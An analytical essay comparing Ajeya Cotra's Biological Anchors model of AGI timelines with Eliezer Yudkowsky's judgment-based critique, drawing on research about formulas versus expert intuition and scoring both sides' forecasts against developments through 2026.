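When Bio Anchors was new, Scott Alexander remarked in *Biological Anchors* that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. In December 2025, Yudkowsky alleged that its effect on funding had been harmful. He believed that Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had used bad reasoning to reach a median of thirty years or more until AGI and a risk of "utter ruin" of about 10% or less, that both conclusions were bad, and that they had determined where the money went. His evidence included conversations in which Open Philanthropy staff told him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views.

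He asked for evidence against this from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of risk had been able to direct substantial amounts of money. It wouldn't be enough that some staff disagreed or that the organisation invited dissenters to speak.

The defender of biological anchors conceded that if one had to assign Open Philanthropy a single view in about 2020, "~30 year median timelines" and a 10% chance of ruin would be fair. But he and another participant denied that these numbers determined the grants. The other participant had the impression that most of the organisation's safety funding went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than that. Many of the staff thought such futures were easier to influence, and some also thought they were likely. He quoted a 2016 post in which Karnofsky said that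 an important reason he prioritised the subject was his belief that there was at least a 10% chance of advanced AI within twenty years.

An example shows why a late median doesn't imply slow projects. Suppose there is a 15% chance that TAI arrives by 2036. A funder can support a quick project that helps only if it does, or a slow project that helps only if it doesn't. If the quick project does eight times as much good when its moment comes, the expected benefits are

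quick: 0.15 × 8 = 1.2

slow: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

and the funder should choose the quick project, even though it will probably turn out to be useless. The probability still matters, however. If the quick project does only three times as much good, it loses by 0.45 to 0.85. Raise the chance of early TAI to 50%, and it wins by 1.5 to 0.5. So a funder with a median of 2050 can still spend heavily on early dates, but if the median is too late, it will reject some projects it should have supported. The participants' answer weakens Yudkowsky's charge without disposing of it.

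Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He thinks that when funders say AI is probably distant and probably won't kill everyone, but that they will pay for some papers just in case, they get papers that do more harm than good. He attributes this partly to which researchers the funders select and partly to researchers knowing who pays them. The second participant said this poorly described what the staff believed at the time. Both men argued mostly from memory and impressions, and neither produced a list of grants showing which dates each grant was based on.

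In 2021 Karnofsky left the question of method for a possible later post, and his reply in the same discussion comes closest to answering it. He accepts that his timelines may count as bad, depending on how much of the later change people could have foreseen. But he doesn't think a wrong forecast shows that the decisions based on it were wrong. Forecasting takes a lot of work, and he tries to do only as much as a good decision requires. He compares himself to a trader who works much harder on deciding whether to buy a share and how to hedge unwanted risks than on estimating a full probability distribution for its price.

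He says that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty of reason for urgency. He also thinks following people with shorter timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of those people wanted more money for technical alignment research and less for policy, and some treated the amount spent as a measure of success.

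On this account, Bio Anchors played a smaller part in the organisation's decisions than its length or Yudkowsky's criticism suggests. Karnofsky needed to know that early dates were likely enough to prepare for, and he already believed that in 2016. His defence depends on how he and his colleagues moved from probabilities to grants, a step they never published as a model others could rerun. Karnofsky's critics therefore have to rely largely on what people remember, while Cotra's can show which of her inputs they would change.

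## What research on judgment says about formulas and experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with experienced judges since the mid-twentieth century, mostly on questions whose answers eventually become known. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Typically, a clinician studied a person's file and predicted whether that person would succeed at college, relapse or become violent, and a researcher made the same prediction by putting a few items from the file into a formula. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case.

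Later studies mostly had the same result. Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 of them in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. Kahneman and Klein report that 63 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician, and 65 showed no difference. So the clinicians matched the formula in about half the studies but rarely beat it. All the studies were about human health and behaviour, not the arrival of a technology, and the review excluded even weather forecasts.

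### Why crude formulas do well

Robyn Dawes showed that the advantage of formulas over experts hardly depends on careful statistical fitting. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes graduate students at the University of Oregon whose teachers rated them some years after admission. The admissions committee's original opinions had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A fitted formula that used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38. Dawes then put the three measures on a common scale and added them, which gave 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed, so the exact gap is uncertain.

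Dawes's most memorable formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises asking couples how happy they are before they start counting; one woman who counted first decided to file for divorce.

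Crude weights work because different sensible weights put cases in nearly the same order. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>2</sup>) = 4/5 = 0.8

even though the second formula reverses the weights of the first. Fitted weights also pick up accidents in the data. Dawes says a researcher needs 15 or 20 observations for every variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights do.

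People still have to choose the variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes, expert doctors did this well but were bad at combining what they found. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated how severe each case was overall. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did predict survival.

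### A formula that does better than the person it copies

Suppose an admissions tutor gives applicants a score out of ten. On an ordinary day, her score is the average of an applicant's exam mark and school grades. On good days she adds a point, and on bad days she takes one off. She meets Anna, who has an 8 and a 6, on a bad day and gives her 6. She meets Ben, who has a 7 and a 6, on a good day and gives him 7.5. She has ranked Ben higher, although Anna is stronger by the tutor's own standards.

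Somebody who fits a formula to several hundred of her scores will recover the plain average, because the good and bad days cancel out. The formula gives Anna 7 and Ben 6.5. If exam marks and grades predict anything, it will choose better students than the tutor does over the long run, using only what she already knew. As long as her departures from the formula are pure noise,

r<sub>tutor</sub> = R × r<sub>formula</sub>

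where each r is a correlation with how the students turn out and R is the correlation between her scores and the formula's.

Lewis Goldberg tried this with 29 clinical psychologists, who looked at the personality test results of 861 patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula from each psychologist's judgments, and 26 of the 29 did worse than the formula that copied them. Their average correlation with the truth was 0.28 and the formulas' was 0.31, a gap that noise alone would produce if R were 0.9. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan collected this and similar studies, and also tried weights chosen at random, apart from making sure each variable pointed the right way:

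| Prediction | Judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted formula on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

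Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better. So the judges' useful contribution was knowing whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction, not how much it matters. The formula then applied that knowledge the same way every time.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they classified 74% correctly, compared with 72% for the formulas that copied their judgments. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some badly skewed financial ratios, and found that most of the formulas did better than the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right for 80% of the firms.

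### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to have appeared in the data.

Experts tend to see too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that justify overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 70 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in 20. If she picks those 20 no better than chance, she corrects 6 mistakes and spoils 14 right answers, which leaves 62 right. She improves on the formula only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. The clinicians in Meehl's review had extra information that could have revealed broken legs, but they still did worse overall. Dawes recalls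 that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although nobody had ever found a clinician who did better.

Yudkowsky says Bio Anchors leaves out a decisive factor, which is how new knowledge will change the amount of computation AGI needs. This factor resembles the broken leg in Meehl's example but is harder to verify. Anyone can confirm that the professor's leg is broken and will agree that he is staying at home. The methods Yudkowsky expects don't exist yet, so he is adding a forecast, and he keeps some of his reasons for it private. Other people can name missing factors that point to later dates, such as a shortage of suitable training data. The speedup from AI that does AI research is closer to Meehl's example, because Cotra's critics could describe it, it could only bring the date forward, and Davidson was able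 to add it to the model.

In his example, Meehl also assumes that the equation works for other professors on other evenings. Yudkowsky doesn't think the comparison with biology ever worked, so he is rejecting the equation rather than making an exception to it. People would normally settle such a disagreement by testing the equation on past cases, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to test it on.

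### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgment. Klein studied people whose intuitions are very good, including firefighting commanders. These commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. The two expected to disagree when they began writing together, but found they agreed about most things.

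They accept that people can know more than they can say. In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases, identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and turned these signs into a course for new nurses. Yudkowsky's claim to have a skill that he can't fully put into words is therefore plausible in itself. But the nurses' skill could be checked against blood tests, and with help they passed much of it on.

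Feeling certain is not evidence of such a skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel certain.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop reliable intuition only where observable signs have a stable relation to what happens next, and only after long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise depends on such conditions. Chess, firefighting and much of medicine meet them, but choosing individual shares and long-range political forecasting don't.

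AGI forecasting clearly fails the requirement for feedback, because a forecast for 2050 may go unscored for decades. It is less clear whether there are reliable signs to learn. Computing has become cheaper fairly steadily for a long time, so some of what affects the date is regular. But nobody can say which signs usually appear ten years before AGI.

The feedback that forecasters do get may also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who kept correctly predicting which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was infecting them. AGI forecasters face a milder version of this problem, because so far only forecasts of early dates could have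 been proved wrong.

People can also be expert at one part of their work and poor at another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. An AI researcher who finds out within days whether an experiment worked may develop an excellent sense of which experiments will work, but that gives no practice at predicting when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky mainly claims to be good at recognising weak arguments, which he has practised for decades. That claim does better on the test than a claim to know when AGI will arrive would. Still, his feedback has been slow, and he has often had to decide for himself whether an argument had failed.

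### The same test for formulas

Formulas also have demanding requirements. Kahneman and Klein say that people building one need confidence that they have listed the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete. The work also has to be worth its cost.

Bio Anchors easily meets the last condition, since a foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars can afford a year or so of work. It does badly on the others. There are no similar cases, people disagree about what would count as AGI, Cotra left out research done by AI, and Yudkowsky's main prediction is that conditions will change. The studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed compared predictions with outcomes that somebody could look up. Nobody can look up the date of AGI, so the record of formulas in psychology doesn't support the date that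 Cotra's formula produces.

Dawes recommended formulas in some cases where nobody can measure the outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and their opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, then had ballistics experts rate how likely each bullet was to stop somebody from shooting back, cause serious injury, and harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the three ratings, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people and less likely to cause serious injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it.

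The Denver formula only had to rank the bullets, so its success doesn't by itself justify models such as Bio Anchors, which have to estimate a date. Dawes defends correlation as a measure of success because most social choices are comparative. A formula that dates every event thirty years too late still ranks the events correctly, and its correlation with the true dates is the same as if it had made no error, but that error would ruin a forecast of a single date. Bio Anchors also lacks the robustness that Dawes found in rankings, which hardly change when the weights do. Changing Cotra's inputs can move her median by decades.

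Dawes also disputed the claim that formulas would lose their advantage on long-range questions. He wrote that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so a formula would have to get worse faster than intuition does, and nobody had shown that this happens. This is a good argument for a formula that has already done better than intuition on short-range questions, but it doesn't support one that nobody has been able to score.

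### Splitting an estimate into parts

Researchers have also tested a practice closer to Bio Anchors, which is breaking a hard estimate into easier ones and multiplying the answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten problems to 280 people recruited through newspaper advertisements. They randomly assigned people to estimate each quantity directly or to estimate its parts. For seven of the problems, the table shows the factor by which the typical answer missed the truth, so 2 means twice or half the right figure.

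| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US each year | 24,100,000 | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide each year | 4,243,000,000 | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
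| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the problem into parts improved estimates of five of the six very large quantities and worsened estimates of three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twentyfold gain on the large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors gives a typical gain of three or four times.

People have little feel for very large numbers, as a misprint in this literature shows. An earlier paper of Armstrong's reported that a Philadelphia radio station received 66.5 billion cards in a contest, when the correct figure was 66.5 million. Neither he nor his co-authors noticed the error while proofreading, and other researchers repeated the number without questioning it.

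Splitting a problem helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. Multiplying two estimates that are each 20% too high gives an answer 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. (Low probabilities compound similarly in the multiple-stage fallacy.) In the question about Argentine immigrants, people's guesses about each part varied as much as their direct guesses about the total, and multiplying them made the answers worse.

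Cotra had good reason to split up her estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative system, because people can't guess that kind of number directly. But MacGregor and Armstrong's participants had some everyday knowledge of the parts, such as roughly how common cars are, whereas nobody knows how long the effective horizon will have to be. Cotra's errors may also be in the same direction. Somebody who thinks intelligence is simpler than it is will probably set the requirement too low and expect algorithms to improve too quickly, and both mistakes make the date too early.

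The final answer, however, is a year, which isn't an extreme number. People who guess it directly are unlikely to miss by a factor of 93, so the calculation has less error to correct.

In a later paper, *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split up time series in which different forces push in opposite directions. Road deaths are an example, since people drive more over the years while each mile becomes safer. They made 800 forecasts of up to ten years ahead. Splitting cut the error by more than half in the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for it, and made little difference in the other three. These results are encouraging for models that forecast hardware prices and spending separately, but the researchers had 16 to 56 years of data on what they were predicting.

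### One big idea or many

Tetlock, whose later research identified the superforecasters, spent about two decades collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he sorted the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained most events with one big idea, while "foxes" drew on many and were readier to admit exceptions. The foxes predicted better, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts about their own speciality.

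Yudkowsky resembles a hedgehog because he relies so much on a deep theory of intelligence. Cotra's six anchors don't make her a fox, because they all go through the same formula and depend on the same view of how training works. Karnofsky's advice to look at a decision from several separate perspectives is closer to what Tetlock's foxes did. Foxes can write their calculations down or keep them in their heads, so Tetlock's result doesn't favour either explicit models or trained judgment. It counts against using only one model, whether it is in a spreadsheet or not.

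Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs is also weak evidence about questions whose answers are decades away. He didn't assign people to think like foxes, so something else about the foxes may explain their success. Most of his questions had answers within about ten years. Doing better than hedgehogs is also a low standard, since Kahneman and Klein report that his experts as a group were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that large historical developments are too complex to predict, and ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

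If the arrival of AGI depends on accidents like these, trained judgment and formulas will both fail, and only a very wide distribution of arrival dates makes sense. The falling price of computation doesn't depend much on any one person, but the discovery of a new method might.

### What carries over to a single event

The finding about inconsistency carries over best to AGI forecasting, because inconsistency comes from the judge rather than the question. A forecaster can test herself by writing down her probability of AGI by 2040, then answering again six months later if nothing relevant has changed. If the answers differ, at least one of them contains noise. A written rule would remove that noise, but it would give the same bad answer every time if it had no connection to the truth.

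Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". For AGI, this suggests letting experienced people decide what matters and using a calculation to combine it. In these studies, people have done well at choosing variables but badly at combining them. Yudkowsky's sense of which possibilities are worth taking seriously would therefore be most useful for the first task, while a date he produced by weighing everything in his head would depend on the second. Cotra also had to do some combining by judgment when she decided that the errors in her model roughly cancelled out.

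Kahneman and Klein also recommend Klein's "premortem", which doesn't require any past cases. Team members imagine that their plan has failed completely, and each spends two minutes writing down why. People think of more problems when told that the failure has already happened. A forecaster with a median of 2050 could imagine that AGI arrived in 2029 and explain how, then imagine that it still hadn't arrived in 2080 and explain why. She would probably find a factor or two she had missed, such as AI that speeds up its own development, but she couldn't learn from the exercise how many years to allow for it.

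Practice is harder to arrange, but forecasters can get some by predicting things that will happen sooner. Cotra's model needed figures for the price of computation and the cost of the largest training run in 2025, which anyone could compare with what happened. A forecaster who works by intuition can get the same feedback by writing down what she expects AI to be able to do next year. Both forecasters would learn how wrong they tend to be and in which direction, though they wouldn't learn directly whether AGI will arrive in 2035 or 2060.

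## How the two approaches have fared since 2020

Nobody can yet score forecasts that AGI will arrive around 2050 or well before then. But Cotra also had to predict hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress in the 2020s, and people can compare those predictions with what happened. Yudkowsky gave far fewer numbers, though he has made enough claims about nearer events to have a rough track record. On two questions, forecasters using different methods gave numbers for the same thing.

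### The inputs to Bio Anchors

In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox put newer Epoch AI measurements into Davidson's compute-centric model. Scott Alexander used Crox's work in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, which compares the figures Cotra and Davidson assumed with those Epoch AI measured, each expressed as a multiple per year.

| Quantity | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
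| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product of the two) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the present boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs, which accounts for some of the gap in the first row. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were far too low. Crox's own post gives about 2.5 and 12 for effective compute instead of 3.6 and 10.7, so the size of the error depends on whose figures one uses.

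Small differences in yearly growth add up quickly. Six years at 3.6 times a year multiply effective compute by about 2,200, and six years at 10.7 multiply it by about 1.5 million. The simplified sum from earlier, in which TAI needs 12 orders of magnitude more computation than the largest training run of 2020, shows how much each error mattered to the date:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, per year | Wait from 2020 | Date |
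|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra assumed | 3.6 | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| Only computation corrected | 4.7 | 17.9 years | 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 years | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nearly all of the error. Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", even when the forecaster gets almost everything else right.

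Cotra underestimated the speed of algorithmic progress for two reasons. Alexander says later research found that the apparent speed varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Her main source measured progress on an easy task, matching an image-recognition network from 2012, but advancing the frontier of AI is a hard one. She then assumed a rate even slower than the one her source had measured.

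With the measured halving time of 16 months and no adjustment, the calculation gives a wait of 18 years. Cotra's adjustment therefore added about three and a half years, and the choice of an easy task added about five. Her judgment made the forecast worse, but someone who used the published data without adjustment would still have made more than half of the error.

According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn's complaint that Cotra entered the halving time of algorithms as a fixed value instead of a range. She acknowledged her uncertainty in the text but did not include it in the calculation. If she had put even a 20% chance on algorithms improving threefold each year, the simplified calculation would have given a 20% chance of a date around 2033.

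### How much the corrections explain

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gave 2030, which matches current opinion, when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers. But by Crox's own account, faster growth in effective compute moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also lowered the amount of computation assumed necessary for full automation from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>.

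Crox based this second change on an estimate that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, so Crox could use the 2.5% estimate to calculate how much effective compute reaching 100% would require. He says the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence and calls this the more debatable of his two changes. On its own, it moves the date to 2032, a larger shift than the measured growth rates produce.

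Roughly half of the improvement therefore comes from measurement and half from a new judgment, which Crox made when many people in AI already expected AGI within a few years. The corrected model agrees with current opinion partly because Crox knew that opinion when choosing one of the inputs. The input may still be right, but the agreement supports the model less than Alexander suggests.

### What people now measure as algorithmic progress

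The corrected figure of 3.0 isn't settled either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI estimates the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reaches a very different answer. It estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model's abilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, including improvements that developers make after the main stage of training. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. People widely believe that their developers used enormous amounts of computation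 to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could match them with much less computation. The commenter expected the method to give about the same answer as earlier work if those two models were excluded.

The choice of rate affects the date considerably. If the simplified sum uses 10.7 until the start of 2023 and a higher estimate after that, TAI becomes affordable in 2028 with an estimate of 16 times a year, and in late 2026 with 60 times a year. But the cost of matching last year's models may fall much faster than the cost of building something better than any of them, which is the cost that matters for forecasting AGI. The commenter's objection is a good reason to prefer a rate near 3 in this formula.

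Faster progress also exposes a weakness that hardly anyone had noticed in 2020. Cotra's requirement describes what TAI would take with 2020 algorithms. To judge how far those algorithms fell short of the brain, she compared artificial devices with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays David Schneider-Joseph's point that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of AI and would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

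If so, nothing ties the requirement to the year 2020. Choosing a year that is wrong by two decades would shift the forecast by about four years at Cotra's growth rates and about nine at the measured rates. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that a biological estimate made in any year will put AGI the same number of years away. Alexander asked his readers whether everyone had missed the point.

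### Yudkowsky's verdict on his own critique

In December 2025, Yudkowsky called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* "clearly correct in retrospect". Some of the dialogue's claims have held up much better than others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best criticism of Cotra's model concerns its assumption that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he used a backtest to argue, correctly, that this rate was too slow, though he offered no figure of his own. He also said that even a modest advance within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it halved the computation required faster than every two years. Developers have since halved it about every eight months. At the measured rate, two years of progress reduce it by a factor of nine, compared with at most two under Cotra's assumption.

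Yudkowsky's expectation of a new method is harder to judge. Alexander thinks no change of the kind Yudkowsky described has happened, because AI has mostly improved through more computation and steadily better use of it. He sees one relevant break in the trends, around 2024, when developers began to let models do much more computation while working out an answer ("test-time compute"). He considers this break too small to count.

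*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that test-time compute does count as a paradigm shift. It says GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so much of the recent improvement must have come from something else. A commenter replied that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person, so it adds little to the gains from larger training runs. Yudkowsky had said that a better way of dividing a network into parts would be a "relatively small paradigm shift" within deep learning, and would still spoil the Bio Anchors calculation. Test-time compute seems to be a shift of about that size.

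Eliezer had also allowed that AGI might not need a new method. If it came as early as 2025, he says, developers might build it with technology much like that of 2021, but then Cotra's forecast must have failed somewhere else. Alexander gives him credit for this argument. Either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected, or researchers would have time to find something better, and both would bring the date forward.

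Yudkowsky's broadest claim, that comparisons with biology are worthless for predicting when AGI will arrive, remains untested. Nobody knows how much computation AGI will require, so nobody can say how far off Cotra's anchors were. Alexander thinks that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that needs to plan hours or days ahead, gives almost the same date on its own as the full set.

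*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% after giving a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens. The two may cancel out, but you would trust the rest of the forecast less. The same post explains when rough estimates work. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of

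2<sup>√5</sup> ≈ 4.7

which is good enough for many purposes. If one factor has no connection to reality, the product doesn't either.

The argument is sound, but the worst known error in Bio Anchors is in an ordinary, measurable quantity. The form of the model didn't force a forecast of 2050 either, since Kokotajlo got 2030 from the same spreadsheet. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky treats the model mainly as a soft upper limit, and on that reading an early arrival wouldn't count against it.

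A commenter who sides with Yudkowsky tells a story about a retired engineer who examines a broken machine for an hour and marks the fault with chalk. He bills the company $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter compares commissioning a 169-page report to making the mark, and thinks that reaching a correct conclusion takes tacit knowledge like the engineer's. But the company in the story can open the machine and confirm that the engineer is right before it pays. A funder reading two opinions about AGI in 2021 had no comparable way to check them.

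### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

| Year | Claim | How it looks in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A self-improving AI will take off in 2020, and a war with nanotechnology will come before 2015 | Wrong on both counts |
| 2017 | An even-odds bet that AI will have killed everyone by 1 January 2030 | Undecided |
| 2021 | The exact GPT design, at the size of a brain, will level off at about GPT-4's ability | Untested as stated, but doubtful |
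| 2021 | "Mixture-of-experts" networks probably won't go anywhere | Wrong |
| 2021 | A forecast centred on 2050 is too late | Probably right |
| 2022 | Scaling up ChatGPT won't be enough for AGI, which will take surprisingly long | First part plausible, second part too vague to score |

Yudkowsky was 19 when he made the 1999 forecast. He included it in the dialogue after Luke Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, said he ought to acknowledge it. The lesson he drew was that he had been so plainly wrong that he couldn't help noticing, whereas someone who puts a very wide distribution around the same bad guess may never have to admit a mistake. Forecasting with distributions does carry this risk, but scoring rules reduce it, because a forecaster who spreads probability over a century scores worse than one who concentrates it near the right year.

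The bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan suggests that Yudkowsky gave roughly a 50% chance to catastrophe before 2030. It is an imprecise guide to his beliefs because it is also partly a loan. Nobody could pay him after a catastrophe, so he had to get the money first.

Yudkowsky's claim about GPT would have been easier to test if he had included a few numbers. Nobody has trained a network of the size he described, and developers have changed how they train models since 2021, for instance by using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason through problems at length. His supporters can say that the later systems no longer follow the exact GPT design, and his critics can answer that performance has kept improving with computation, as Alexander reports. If Yudkowsky had given a 70% chance that no network trained only to predict text would beat GPT-4 by a stated margin on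 a stated test, people could have settled the matter.

A mixture-of-experts network consists of many smaller parts, only a few of which work on any given input, so it needs less computation than an ordinary network of the same size. Developers now use the design widely. Yudkowsky was wrong to have a low opinion of it, but he mentioned it as an example of how researchers might make training cheaper, and he was right about that general point. He also said he would have kept quiet about the technique if he had thought it promising, because he didn't want to speed up AI. His published technical guesses therefore leave out the ones he believes in most, so they may make his judgment look worse than it is, and outsiders can't correct for that.

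Yudkowsky said in December 2022, in a remark about ChatGPT, that parents conceiving a child that day might have "a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. A participant in the 2025 discussion of Open Philanthropy calculated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028. If "a fair chance" means about one half, Yudkowsky's median for the end of the world was late 2028. The participant guessed that Cotra's 2050 date for TAI corresponded to about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and keep the economy running without people. On those readings, Yudkowsky's date will be closer than Cotra's if such an AI arrives before about mid-2042.

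The participant used this to argue that Cotra's forecast hadn't obviously aged worse. He also expected several well-known forecasts of AGI by 2027 to fail, and thought she would then deserve some credit for resisting them. But opinion has moved steadily away from the date she gave in 2020. Alexander puts the current range at the late 2020s to the 2040s, Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by 2022, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All of this is evidence of what informed people now believe, and they could all be wrong.

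An informal forecast can be easier to score than this. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He published no model, but anyone will be able to check his forecast in a few years. Yudkowsky quotes the sentence in his dialogue as a sensible way to state an estimate.

### Cotra's shorter forecasts

Cotra still makes forecasts, and most of the recent ones are judgments stated with numbers or clear conditions. In December 2024, she registered predictions for the end of 2025. When she scored them, she found they were somewhat too high for benchmark results and far too low for AI companies' revenue.

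She made another set of predictions on 14 January 2026. Within about two months, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her figures for software engineering, the main one being for METR's time horizon, already looked much too conservative. By the summer she had also decided that she was wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When she scored that prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

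Because Cotra wrote down her forecasts, she can see that she underestimated progress in 2020, erred in both directions in 2025, and underestimated progress again in early 2026.

### The Olympiad bet

In February 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, from 2022 to 2025. Christiano described the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. On the prediction site Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* summarises them as less than 8% for Christiano and more than 16% for Yudkowsky. The AI had to exist before the contest it entered and work under time limits like those of an earlier challenge for AI systems.

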